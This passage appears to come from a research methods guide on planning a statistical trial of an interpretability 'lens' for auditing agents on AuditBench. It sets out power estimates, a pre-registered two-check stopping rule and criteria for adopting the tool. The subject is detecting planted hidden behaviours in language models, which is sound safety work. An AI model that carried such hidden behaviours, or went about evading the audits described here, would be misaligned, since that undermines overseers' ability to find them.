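| 28 | 16 | 448 | 13.2 points |
| 28 | 64 | 1,792 | 10.6 points |
| 125 | 64 | 8,000 | 5.0 points |

Doubling the audits on the same 14 behaviours gains almost nothing. Testing twice as many behaviours does better than the first row, even with half as many audits in total. The team should estimate $\tau$ from the planted-behaviour test, because the whole table depends on $\tau$.

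A team that can build only 28 behaviours has no realistic chance of confirming a 5-point gain. It should say so before starting and plan the trial around a gain of about 11 points. With 64 audits per behaviour in each of the three conditions, the trial takes 5,376 audits. At AuditBench's limit of 25,000 tokens per audit, the agent would write up to about 134 million tokens.

### When to stop

A team that checks its results repeatedly and stops as soon as they look significant will adopt too many useless tools. Two checks at the usual 5% level raise the chance of a false positive to about 8%. In this plan, the team therefore fixes two checks in advance, one after 14 behaviours and one after all 28, and requires a p-value below 0.005 at the first and below 0.048 at the second. It calculates both p-values from one average per behaviour, not from individual audits.

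The trial also stops after 14 behaviours if the estimated uplift is zero or negative. A tool with a true uplift of 11 points would fail this check only about 2% of the time. If anyone changes the tool or the agent's instructions during the trial, the count restarts with new behaviours.

At the end, the team adopts the lens if it passes the threshold, beats the condition with the wrong target's output, and doesn't increase false accusations. Suppose instead that the estimate is 4 points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 11. The team should then record that the lens may be worth having or may do nothing. Because the claim requires evidence that the lens helps, the lens stays out of the standard audit. An auditor can still use it for leads if someone checks each one by another method.
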